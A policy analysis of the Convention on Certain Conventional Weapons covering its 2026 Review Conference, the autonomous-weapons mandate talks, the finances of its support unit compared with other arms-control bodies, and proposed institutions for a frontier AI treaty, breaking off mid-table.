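The conferences have become much shorter. The first took six weeks in all, the next three took about two weeks each, and every conference since 2016 has lasted five days. Preparation has shrunk too. Before the 2006 conference, a group of experts held its fifteenth session and submitted a draft final document, according to the United Nations' *Procedural Report* (2006). In 2026 the parties had a three-day Preparatory Committee and some informal consultations. A dispute that takes up the opening day now uses up a fifth of the conference.

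### What has to wait for a Review Conference

Very few decisions have to wait for a five-year Review Conference. The parties adopted Protocol V at their Annual Meeting in November 2003, halfway between two Review Conferences. At Annual Meetings they also started the talks on autonomous weapons, created the support unit, rewrote the financial rules and set up the Working Capital Fund.

In practice, a few decisions have come only from Review Conferences. The parties have amended the Convention itself only once, at the 2001 conference. Review Conferences adopt the rules of procedure that Annual Meetings have to confirm, and they issue a final declaration that reviews the treaty article by article. The 2021 conference also approved budgets for several years at once.

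Most of the declaration is routine. In 2016 the parties "noted" the provisions of several articles. But in the same document they called on governments to submit compliance reports, made each year's chair responsible for encouraging them to do so, and required the support unit to report regularly on who had paid. An Annual Meeting could have given the same instructions. A Review Conference's main advantage is that governments prepare for it, send more senior people and feel some pressure to leave with a result.

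### Seven months without a president

In November 2025, after the Eastern European group gave up its turn, the parties asked the Non-Aligned Movement to name a president for the Seventh Review Conference. Kafeero, who chaired the meeting, called the task urgent, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025).

The movement found no candidate, so the invitation passed to the Western group, which nominated Julian Thöni, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, on 17 June 2026. The parties endorsed the choice a week later, less than five months before the opening day.

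Thöni moved quickly, circulating draft papers for the Preparatory Committee on 30 June and holding the first informal consultations on 8 July. A president chosen in November could have spent the winter and spring on the observer dispute, which everyone knew was coming. The extra months probably would not have settled it, given Russia's refusals since 2023.

### The September preparations

The Preparatory Committee met from 7 to 9 September, starting on the Monday after the expert group's final session. United Nations staff had estimated that it would cost 99,400 dollars. Adding the 299,100 dollars for the conference brings the total for the eight days of meetings to 398,500 dollars.

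Russia let the committee confirm the rules of procedure, subject to the conditions on non-governmental speakers described earlier. Its delegate stressed that this applied only to a technical meeting and set no precedent for November. He also regretted that a compromise offered by the chair of the Amended Protocol II conference had been poorly received, especially by European Union countries. His remarks, recorded in the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), were a fair warning of what happened ten weeks later.

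The committee's agenda included a separate item on finances, with a presentation by the secretariat. Russia and the United States had already raised the subject in their opening statements. Russia urged every party to pay in full and on time, and wanted the support unit's staff contracts to have priority. The United States praised the 2021 financial reforms and asked for a full update on them before the conference. Its delegate called financial stewardship a shared responsibility, "not the burden of a few". Both governments later resisted a mandate to negotiate binding rules, but neither showed any sign of wanting to deprive the institution of funding.

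The committee also had a cheap substitute for the summary records that the parties had largely given up. UN Web TV broadcast the meeting, and software transcribed the speeches. Nobody checks the transcript for accuracy, and it gives the chair's surname as Thoni, Thorne, Toni and Tony. Still, anyone can read what governments said, as long as the meeting is formal and the microphones are on.

### Rival mandates

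The main business of the conference was the expert group's next mandate. The group had finished its work in September with an agreed set of "elements", or building blocks for a future text. They include a responsible human chain of command, limits on the area and duration of an operation, safeguards against biased data, and the principle that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes a joint statement of September 2025, in which Brazil told the expert group that 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. A year later, the number had risen to more than 70.

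Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on new protocols, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already suggested a faster schedule.

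The United States set out its alternative in a working paper dated 4 November. It argued that a non-binding instrument would be easier to update and that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the adopted final document, compares the proposals with the outcome. It also gives an official estimate of 348,700 dollars for the ten days of expert meetings in 2027, or 34,870 dollars a day. The last column of the table below applies that daily rate to each plan.

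| Plan | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days | Rough cost of the meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 Annual Meeting | 25 in one year | $872,000 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 Annual Meeting | 30 over two years | $1,046,000 |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 30 over three years | $1,046,000 |
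| Adopted | Instrument, legal force undecided | Report to the 2028 Annual Meeting | 20 over two years | $697,000 |

Schialer's plan would have cost about 174,000 dollars a year more than the one the parties adopted, a difference equal to roughly 13 percent of the 2025 bill. The arguments over the mandate were about whether to negotiate binding rules. No reported objection concerned the cost, though some governments may have cared about it.

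On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

### Five days and a night

Arete News reported from Geneva that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, 16 November, because of the dispute over observers. Euronews, cited in EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), identified the observers as the European Union and civil-society groups. The parties continued informally, as they had at the Annual Meetings of 2023 and 2024.

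The blocked agenda did not stop the talks on the mandate. Schialer's proposal had the support of a clear majority early in the week. The most detailed account of what followed is by Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a fund that supports efforts to regulate these weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the wording through the last two days:

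- By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed, surrounded all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal. Somebody had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that would be, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty with protocols.
- During the night, the protocol became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
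- At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Delegates said in the corridors that the head of Russia's delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no redrafting could have kept a reference to negotiations in the text that night. Supporters of a treaty made most of the concessions, partly because the old mandate had expired. Without a decision by the conference, the expert group would have had no further work, an outcome Russia could accept more easily than they could.

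### What the parties adopted

Early on Saturday 21 November, the parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The group will examine how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help governments apply it, and whether the law needs further development. Its report to the 2028 Annual Meeting is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

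The decisions on money and staff were more straightforward:

- The expert group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, at the estimated cost of 348,700 dollars.
- The support unit will get one additional full-time post to handle the extra work.
- The next Annual Meeting will take place on 10–12 November 2027, and the Eighth Review Conference in 2031.

If the additional post is a professional one, it would give the unit the three professionals that the presiding officers asked for in 2008. UNODA estimates that the two existing posts will cost an average of about 310,000 dollars in 2026. A third at that average would add nearly a quarter to the 2025 bill, though a junior post would cost less. With a third post at the average cost and other costs near their 2025 level, the parties would owe about 1.7 million dollars for 2027.

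The Working Capital Fund would also cover a larger staff for less time. At the same average salary cost, its 2025 balance could pay three officers for a little over five months, compared with almost eight months for two. The parties would need to raise about another half a million dollars to reach their own target of a full year's coverage.

The expansion is the first since the parties created the unit, and they agreed to it at a conference that never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Money was not the obstacle to agreement. A draft report available on Friday afternoon already recorded approval of the expert group's 2027 costs, according to EconoTimes, while the parties had yet to agree on the mandate those costs would cover.

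日本時事新聞 reports that the parties could not formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working, and that they left out the opening part of the final declaration because they disagreed on it. In September, New Zealand had wanted attention to incendiary weapons and anti-vehicle mines, and France had wanted more work on improvised bombs. The dispute over observers had nothing to do with these subjects, but it prevented their five-yearly review. Since the parties adopted no new rules, they will probably have the same argument about observers when the Annual Meeting opens in 2027.

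### Failure or a small step?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result an "empty agreement", and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called it a "damp squib". Deen (2026) was headlined *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. The ICRC said the parties had missed an opportunity, though it described the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal. Løvold concluded that governments serious about the problem would have to pursue it outside the CCW.

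News coverage was only slightly less critical. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. 日本時事新聞 saw some progress, because the expert group will now write the instrument itself instead of a list of elements, and has two years instead of three. It also defended the slower route, arguing that Russia, China, North Korea and the United States all declined to support the October resolution, so a treaty without them would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

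The governments that resisted a negotiating mandate gave different reasons. Maria Zakharova, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, called it "premature" to develop restrictions or bans. The United States was willing to produce a text, and proposed a schedule for one, but only if it was not binding. The European Union wanted an ambitious mandate to negotiate but left the legal form open, so its position was closer to the final wording than the campaigners' was.

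The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than the long night suggests, because a mandate to negotiate has not always led to a treaty. In December 2002 the parties told an expert group to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without settling whether it would be binding. Less than a year later they adopted it as Protocol V, which is binding. In 2007 they agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, but four years of work ended in failure at the Fourth Review Conference.

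The new wording gives opponents another chance to object. Under Schialer's text, a party could have blocked the finished protocol. Now it can also block the expert group from recommending a protocol at all, because the group works by consensus too. Governments that expect to need that option had good reason to insist on the new wording.

The weaker content is probably the more serious loss. In its working paper for the conference, the ICRC noted that the experts had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. They had not agreed to ban autonomous weapons that target people, or those whose behaviour nobody can predict. Because "prohibitions and restrictions" was struck from the mandate, supporters of such bans will have to argue for them again from the beginning.

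### Twelve and a half years

The CCW parties agreed at their Annual Meeting in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and held the first discussion in May 2014. They have since made five substantial changes to the mandate.

| Decision | Taken by | New task | Time since May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference | Hold formal talks in an expert group | 2 years 7 months |
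| November 2019 | Annual Meeting | Develop aspects of a framework of rules and practice | 5 years 6 months |
| December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference | Consider proposals and work out possible measures | 7 years 7 months |
| November 2023 | Annual Meeting | Formulate elements of an instrument | 9 years 6 months |
| November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference | Elaborate the instrument | 12 years 6 months |

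The mandate changed every two and a half years on average, twice as often as the Review Conferences meet. If the expert group reports on time in 2028, fourteen and a half years will have passed before the parties receive a recommendation on whether the rules should be binding. By contrast, the parties adopted Protocol V in November 2003, just under two years after opening expert talks on explosive remnants of war in December 2001.

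Some of the delay came from the calendar. In April 2016, the last informal meeting recommended a formal expert group, but states did not act on the recommendation until the Fifth Review Conference eight months later. Unpaid contributions then pushed the group's first session from April to November 2017, another seven months. The pandemic reduced meeting days in 2020 but did not postpone a decision on the mandate, because the Sixth Review Conference still opened in December 2021.

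The wait from September 2025 to November 2026 is harder to classify. Under the 2023 mandate, which UNODA reprints in the report of the 2025 Annual Meeting, the expert group was to finish preferably by the end of 2025 but report to the Seventh Review Conference. The 42 countries that were ready to negotiate submitted their statement to the November 2025 Annual Meeting, which held no debate. A normal meeting could have considered the statement, but it would almost certainly not have agreed to negotiations, because Russia and the United States were opposed.

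Even if all fourteen of those months count as calendar delay, such delay totals 29 months, about a fifth of the twelve and a half years. Most of the remaining time went on talks in which some governments would not accept the next step. At the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, many states already wanted to negotiate binding rules, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, did not. Two of those three were still holding out at 3:30 a.m. in the talks five years later.

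Annual conferences would therefore have saved the parties a year or two at most. They already have an annual body that can adopt a protocol, as it did in 2003, and the expert group's report will go to that body in 2028. If no party objects, they won't have to wait for the Eighth Review Conference in 2031.

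## What other arms treaties spend on their institutions

The post that the parties added in November 2026 will make the CCW's support unit about as large as the offices that serve several other arms treaties. Organisations that check whether states comply are far bigger. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a 2026 budget of 82.9 million euros, about 67 times the CCW's bill for 2025.

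The OPCW figures in the table below come from its budget decision (OPCW, 2025). The figures for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, come from the ATT Secretariat's *ATT Provisional Budget Estimates for the Financial Year 2027* (2026), and the cluster munitions figures come from the CCM Implementation Support Unit's *2025 Annual Report*. The figures for the mine-ban unit, the nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (the Agency) are rounded and describe the mid-2020s. Safeguards, the Agency's checks on nuclear material, have their own row.

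| Body | Staff | Yearly cost | Source of money | Penalty for not paying | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons support unit | 4 | About $1.4m in the late 2010s, with meetings | Assessed contributions | None | Meetings, records, collecting reports |
| Mine-ban support unit | Director and small team | About CHF 1m, without meetings | Voluntary payments and help from its host | None | Meetings, reports, technical advice |
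| Cluster munitions support unit | Director and small team | CHF 497,138 (2025), without meetings | Invoices, voluntary payments and help from its host | None | Meetings, reports, technical advice |
| Arms Trade Treaty secretariat | 3 | $1,282,966 (2026), with meetings | Assessed contributions and Swiss help | Loss of vote and of eligibility for office after two years | Meetings, reports, help with national controls |
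| OPCW | About 500 | €82.9m (2026), including €33.2m for verification | Assessed contributions; mostly voluntary money for Syria | Loss of vote when debts reach two years' bills | All five, but it can't open investigations on its own initiative |
| CTBTO | About 280 | About $130m | Assessed contributions | Loss of vote after one year | Meetings, technical advice, worldwide monitoring |
| The Agency as a whole | About 2,500 | More than €400m | Assessed and voluntary contributions | Loss of vote when debts reach two years' bills | All five, plus nuclear safety and development work |
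| The Agency's safeguards only | Several hundred | More than €150m | As above | As above | Verification |

Each of these bodies costs either at most a few million dollars a year or at least 80 million. The cheaper ones organise meetings, collect reports and give advice. The expensive ones also employ inspectors or run monitoring stations, which they have to pay for whether or not anyone suspects a violation. The CTBTO operates a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions, although its treaty, adopted in 1996, has not taken effect. Until it does, the organisation can't send inspectors to a suspected test site.

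The OPCW's budget pays for many routine inspections. Its inspectors visited 200 chemical plants in 39 countries in 2025, and members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Its scientific advisers can also work fairly quickly. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that a working group on artificial intelligence, set up in December 2024, had a report ready for members by March 2026.

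Even so, the OPCW's staff can't go wherever they suspect a violation. When asked about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, the director-general said the secretariat had received no sufficiently substantiated request and had no authority to act on its own initiative.

### The biological weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the closest comparison with the CCW. Both treaties have a support unit inside UNODA in Geneva, and the members of both pay under the same UN rules and decide by consensus. The BWC unit had three officers when CCW delegates used it as a model in 2008, and BWC members added a fourth post in 2022.

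The Biological Weapons Convention's debts have the same pattern as the CCW's. In 2018 Brazil and four other members owed more than three quarters of the total, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties*. Members spent most of that year's annual meeting discussing money. Brazil and Venezuela objected to a text that called financial stability a "prerequisite" for the treaty's sustainability, arguing that paying was only one of many obligations. Their objection bewildered the United States, France and Britain. Algeria complained about the "huge cost" of spending the time on finance instead of biology.

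The members did agree on a working capital fund like the one the CCW created a year later. Such a fund can't protect the treaty if a large member withholds money for political reasons. At the same meeting Russia, angry that Swiss authorities had searched its delegation at Geneva airport, threatened to stop its payments and block all decisions if they did it again.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also has no secretariat of its own and has a similar list of debtors. In July 2024, states owed 610,781 dollars for its meetings, according to the United Nations' *Financial report* (2024). About half of that was for a session about to open. Venezuela owed 41 percent of the rest. Many of the other debts were tiny, including 29 dollars from Tuvalu, well below the CCW's minimum bill, and some dated back to 1995.

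The observer dispute with Russia has also held up the annual meetings of the biological weapons treaty, and the treaty's real work happens in a separate group, as the CCW's does. The 2022 Review Conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty, and verification returned to the agenda after 21 years. Earlier verification talks had collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. CBW Events reports that several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the consensus rule prevented it.

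The working group is designing two new mechanisms, one to coordinate help for countries that want to develop peaceful uses of biology and protect themselves against disease, and one to review developments in science and technology. Either would add considerably to the support unit's work.

Progress was slow at first. By the end of the December 2025 session, delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed on about half of the text. The revised draft was four pages longer. In one example of how thin the staff is, an intern from the support unit edited the text live on the screen, fitting amendments inside other amendments. According to CBW Events, the session would have gone even more slowly without this work.

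By August 2026, the unit calculated that 93.5 percent of the text was agreed or nearly agreed, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group had only five working days left, in December. It must adopt its report by consensus, under the mandate reprinted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to wonder privately whether another forum would be better, as campaigners do about the CCW.

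The plans for a larger support unit depend on this text. In December 2025 delegates put off deciding staff numbers until they knew which tasks the unit would get, according to CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025). This order is sensible, but it means that a dispute about any new task also delays the hiring of staff. Even if the working group agreed, a Review Conference or a special conference would have to approve the plans, and governments would probably reopen the text there.

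Money is a further obstacle. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund for the assistance mechanism. South Africa said its financial regulations made voluntary payments difficult, but it could pay an assessed contribution. Both positions are reasonable but hard to reconcile. An assessed fund would need a budget adopted by consensus, and that budget would probably be small. Many delegations said informally that they were already struggling to get approval at home for higher contributions.

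Some of the smaller proposals would be useful in the CCW too. Delegates discussed payment plans for states three or more years in arrears. They also considered adopting standing rules of procedure for Review Conferences, so that each conference would no longer have to adopt them. They agreed that members could fill a vacancy on a scientific committee at an informal meeting, to avoid the cost of a formal one.

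The Biological Weapons Convention's weak institutions haven't made it useless. CBW Events (2026) notes that biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century as many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the weapons' military drawbacks, such as the risk of infecting the side that uses them. But a ban can influence governments without an inspectorate, at least when most of them have little wish to break it.

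### Is a unit steadier outside the UN?

The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), not the UN, hosts the support units for the anti-personnel mine and cluster munitions treaties, so the UN's rule that money must arrive before it renews a contract doesn't apply to their staff. The mine-ban unit depends on voluntary contributions, so states can't strictly be late in paying. The cluster munitions unit invoices states, which makes its payment record easier to compare with the CCW's.

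The table below uses the payments listed in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026), with the final 2025 figures from the unit's annual report. "Invoiced contributions" are what states paid against their bills, and "voluntary extras" are payments on top of that.

| Year | States that paid | Invoiced contributions, as share of budget | Voluntary extras, as share of budget | Total |
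|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 52 | 53% | 43% | 96% |
| 2022 | 61 | 52% | 44% | 96% |
| 2023 | 59 | 58% | 57% | 115% |
| 2024 | 70 | 75% | 22% | 97% |
| 2025 | 69 | 65% | 39% | 104% |

The cluster munitions unit collects a much smaller share of what it invoices than the CCW, which had received 91.4 percent of its 2025 bill by the end of August. In 2021 and 2022, the payments meant to fund the unit covered barely half of its budget. A few governments made up nearly all of the difference. Sweden, Spain and Switzerland made extra contributions worth 28 percent of the unit's 2025 budget.

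The reason is partly legal. Half of the unit's bill covers support for formal meetings, and the other half covers its work during the rest of the year. Most states regard the first half as compulsory because the treaty text mentions the costs of meetings, but several consider the second half voluntary. When members adopted the system in 2015, fifteen declared reservations about how binding it was. A review two years later recommended merging the two halves into a single contribution, but members made few structural changes, according to the CCM Implementation Support Unit's *Financial Procedures of the Implementation Support Unit* (2025).

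Six of the nine governments that paid extra in 2025 were among those fifteen: France, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Spain and Switzerland. So they seem willing to pay for the unit, but not to be obliged to. This works as long as they keep contributing. The unit warns that voluntary money, originally meant for special projects, has become "a hidden mechanism for ensuring the ISU's basic survival".

Still, the staff have been more secure than the CCW's. The cluster munitions unit spent 444,395 francs in 2025 and had another 574,240 in reserve, enough for about fifteen months at that rate. It kept working throughout the period of poor payment shown in the table. The CCW's unit, inside the UN, lost its regular staff around 2018 even though most parties were paying.

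The staff also had time for work beyond meetings. In 2025 they helped five countries that needed more time to clear contaminated land, commenting on their drafts and putting them in touch with specialists. When one member discovered cluster munitions it hadn't known it owned, the unit advised it on how to destroy them safely. The unit received 61 of the 103 annual reports due for 2023, or 59 percent, a slightly higher rate than for the CCW's compliance reports but still low.

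Moving the staff out of the UN does not protect the meetings from funding shortfalls, because the UN still organises the meetings and bills for them separately. The annual meetings on cluster munitions have lasted three or four days, depending on how much money came in. The support unit reports that governments, especially new members and those with few staff, sometimes pay late because they confuse what they owe the unit with what they owe the UN.

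An office outside the UN also needs another organization to host it. In 2025, GICHD gave the cluster munitions unit 138,037 francs' worth of services, including accounting, computers and office space. Without them, the unit would have cost almost a third more to run.

The value of such help is even clearer for the Arms Trade Treaty, whose secretariat is an independent office in Geneva. It has three posts planned for 2027, the same number the CCW's unit will have. Switzerland provides premises, computer support, bookkeeping, personnel services and a half-time assistant. This support is worth 360,594 dollars for 2027, or 28 percent of the secretariat's full cost. It ends in December 2027, and if no one replaces it, members' bills will have to rise by about 27 percent to keep the same three posts. The CCW's parties would face a similar increase if they moved their unit out of the UN.

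But independence allows cheaper meetings. The Arms Trade Treaty budget includes 156,732 dollars for six days of preparatory meetings in 2027, or about 26,000 a day, compared with 34,870 a day for the CCW's expert group. The interpreters work remotely. The Arms Trade Treaty figure somewhat understates the full cost, because the Swiss government pays 92 percent of the rent at the conference centre.

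The treaty also collects its money fairly well. By 18 May 2026, 77 of the 138 states billed had paid, and their bills made up 89 percent of the total. The other 61 owed an average of about 2,300 dollars each. Because each state's bill depends on its income, a treaty can function for years with dozens of small debtors, but it would struggle if one large contributor didn't pay.

### Large organisations run short of cash too

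The OPCW has a budget of more than 80 million euros, but late payments still leave it short of cash. Its members must pay within 30 days of receiving the bill, which it sends in December, and most miss the deadline. In November 2025 the director-general told them that late payments, including by major contributors, had forced the secretariat to use up its reserve that October (OPCW, 2025). Payments in late October then kept it running until the new year.

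In March 2026 the director-general put the withdrawal at 3 million euros and said the secretariat had narrowly avoided another in November. The reserve is supposed to hold 8 to 9 million, so either it was well below its target or the money was counted differently in the two statements. Even a full reserve would fund the OPCW for only about five weeks.

The situation was worse a year later. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that on 23 November 2026 the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The Russian state agency Sputnik, in *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026), puts the shortfall at about 20 million euros. That would cover the CCW's annual bill for sixteen years.

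The United States' share on the UN scale is 22 percent, or roughly 17.6 million euros of the OPCW's 2026 contributions. If the United States has not paid, that would explain most of the gap. According to Sputnik, Dallafior said planned operations would have to pause from 1 December unless money arrived soon. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) gives the date as 1 January.

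The OPCW can take away a member's vote once the member owes two years' contributions. A government can therefore miss a whole year's payment and keep its vote, and by then the organisation may have stopped its inspections. In November 2025, 32 OPCW members were in arrears, so the threat of losing a vote evidently doesn't work on everyone.

Work in Syria is especially vulnerable because members decided to pay for most of it through voluntary contributions. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, October 2026) reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. More than 100 places may have been involved in the former Syrian government's chemical weapons programme. OPCW teams visited 20 of them between March 2025 and March 2026.

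Inspections are also harder to postpone than meetings. If the CCW cancels an expert meeting, the experts can have the same discussion a few months later, but evidence may disappear before a delayed inspection. In January 2026 an OPCW team reached a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might have been chemical weapons, and found them gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them in December and that they had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard. The OPCW had put off the visit in 2025 because the area was unsafe, not because it lacked money, but a delay for lack of money would create the same risk.

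The Agency has a similar problem on a larger scale. The United States is its largest contributor, at about a quarter of the regular budget. For decades it has paid its calendar-year bill late in the year because of the way Congress approves the money, so the Agency has to pay its staff for many months with other members' contributions. The Agency's working capital fund holds about 15 million euros, enough for about two weeks of spending. If a second large contributor is also late, managers have little choice but to delay hiring and purchases, and safeguards are funded from the same account as everything else.

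In relation to their costs, the largest organisations thus have the smallest reserves:

| Body | What the reserve could cover |
|---|---|
| Cluster munitions support unit | About 15 months of its spending |
| CCW support unit | Almost 8 months of salaries for two officers |
| OPCW | About 5 weeks of operations, if full |
| The Agency | About 2 weeks of regular spending |

This is probably because a few friendly governments can fill a small reserve with money left over at the end of a year. Fifteen months of the OPCW's costs would be more than 100 million euros, and no foreign ministry has that much to spare. The smaller bodies can also cut their spending more quickly, by shortening a meeting or translating fewer documents, than an inspectorate with laboratories, equipment and several hundred people under contract.

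Late payments can look like a surplus. If a member pays after the end of the year, the OPCW can no longer spend the money on that year's programme, so its accounts show cash left over. For 2023, this came to 3.4 million euros. Members put more than half of it towards security and cybersecurity, and some towards Syria. The CCW's parties also unexpectedly had money left over when the UN finally closed their old accounts.

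### New START: inspections without a secretariat

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia had some of the most intrusive inspections in arms control but no international staff. It took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to eighteen times a year. They also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when missiles or bombers moved, exchanging more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

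Both governments did this work with their own employees. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads on a particular missile, so inspectors had to check those in person. They chose a missile at the base, and the hosts let them count the objects on its front end under a cover that hid the design. Officials from the two sides met in a Bilateral Consultative Commission to resolve technical disputes. The commission had no permanent office and could not overrule either government.

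The arrangement was expensive, but the two countries paid for it from their own defence and foreign affairs budgets. Neither had to bill the other, and no third country could hold up an inspection by failing to pay.

It was possible because each side already had satellites, trained inspectors and intelligence analysts, and a strong interest in seeing the other's weapons. Access was also reciprocal, so if Russia refused an inspection, it could expect to lose its own access to American bases. Neither side would have been keen to show its missiles to officials from a dozen other countries, so an international inspectorate might have got less access.

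These conditions are hard to reproduce with more members. Two states form one pair, five form ten, and the CCW's 128 parties would form 8,128. Most of those states have no satellites or specialist inspectors and would have to trust the findings of the few that do, so they would have good reason to prefer a common staff. A small group of technically advanced states could perhaps manage without one, if each had about as much to inspect in the other states as it wanted to hide from them.

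Because the inspections relied on two governments, disputes between them could also disrupt the visits. Both sides paused visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume, Russia refused to admit American inspectors, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions denied Russian inspectors the same access. Russia then called off a meeting of the commission planned for that November in Cairo, where the two sides were to discuss the problem.

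In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads. The United States stopped sharing much of its own data in response, and later said it could no longer confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit. The treaty expired in February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection, so neither side could check the limits on the ground for well over a third of the treaty's fifteen years.

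An international secretariat could not have forced Russia to open its bases. North Korea expelled the Agency's inspectors in 2009, and the Agency has not been able to send them back. But its staff still study satellite images of North Korea's nuclear sites and report on them to all members every year. After New START's inspections ended, other countries had only what Washington and Moscow chose to tell them.

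## What a frontier AI treaty would ask of its institutions

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed proposals for a frontier AI treaty, cites the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for governments banning a dangerous technology early. Its draft treaty takes nothing from the CCW's institutions, though. It provides for inspectors inside data centres, an office that can pause the training of an AI model, and some deadlines measured in hours.

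Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in August that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The designs therefore come mostly from researchers, campaigners and companies. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted that few people had tried to draft anything concrete. Enough drafts now exist to compare the offices they would need with the CCW's.

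### A council of two and a technical body

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. Their main proposal is to limit training, the computation that produces an AI model. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

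The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times that much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, must keep the chips at a declared and monitored site.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty by consensus. It would adopt the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites, and appoint and recall the director-general. The director-general would run a Coalition Technical Body with seven divisions, covering areas such as chip tracking, research controls and legal compliance. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

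Parties outside the Council would have much less say than parties to the CCW do. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council could adopt amendments. Only Council members would contribute to the regular budget. The draft gives no figure for that budget or for the number of staff.

### Shanghai and other plans

China has gone furthest in setting up a new organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 states, including Russia, Brazil and South Africa, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A month earlier, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) had ranked WAICO last for institutional development among the AI bodies it compared, because WAICO had only a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. The agreement adds a council, a secretariat, a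 voting rule and a method of setting dues.

WAICO's council tries for consensus but, if that fails, can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, so a single state can't block a decision. If all 29 signatories join, at least 20 must attend a meeting, and if exactly 20 vote, 14 votes are enough to pass a decision. Magliveras puts that last figure at 13 but is more worried about the organisation's early days, because the agreement takes effect after three ratifications and an organisation of three could hold a valid meeting with two members.

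| | CCW | Draft by Scher and colleagues | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | All 128 parties | The United States and China at first | All members, through the council |
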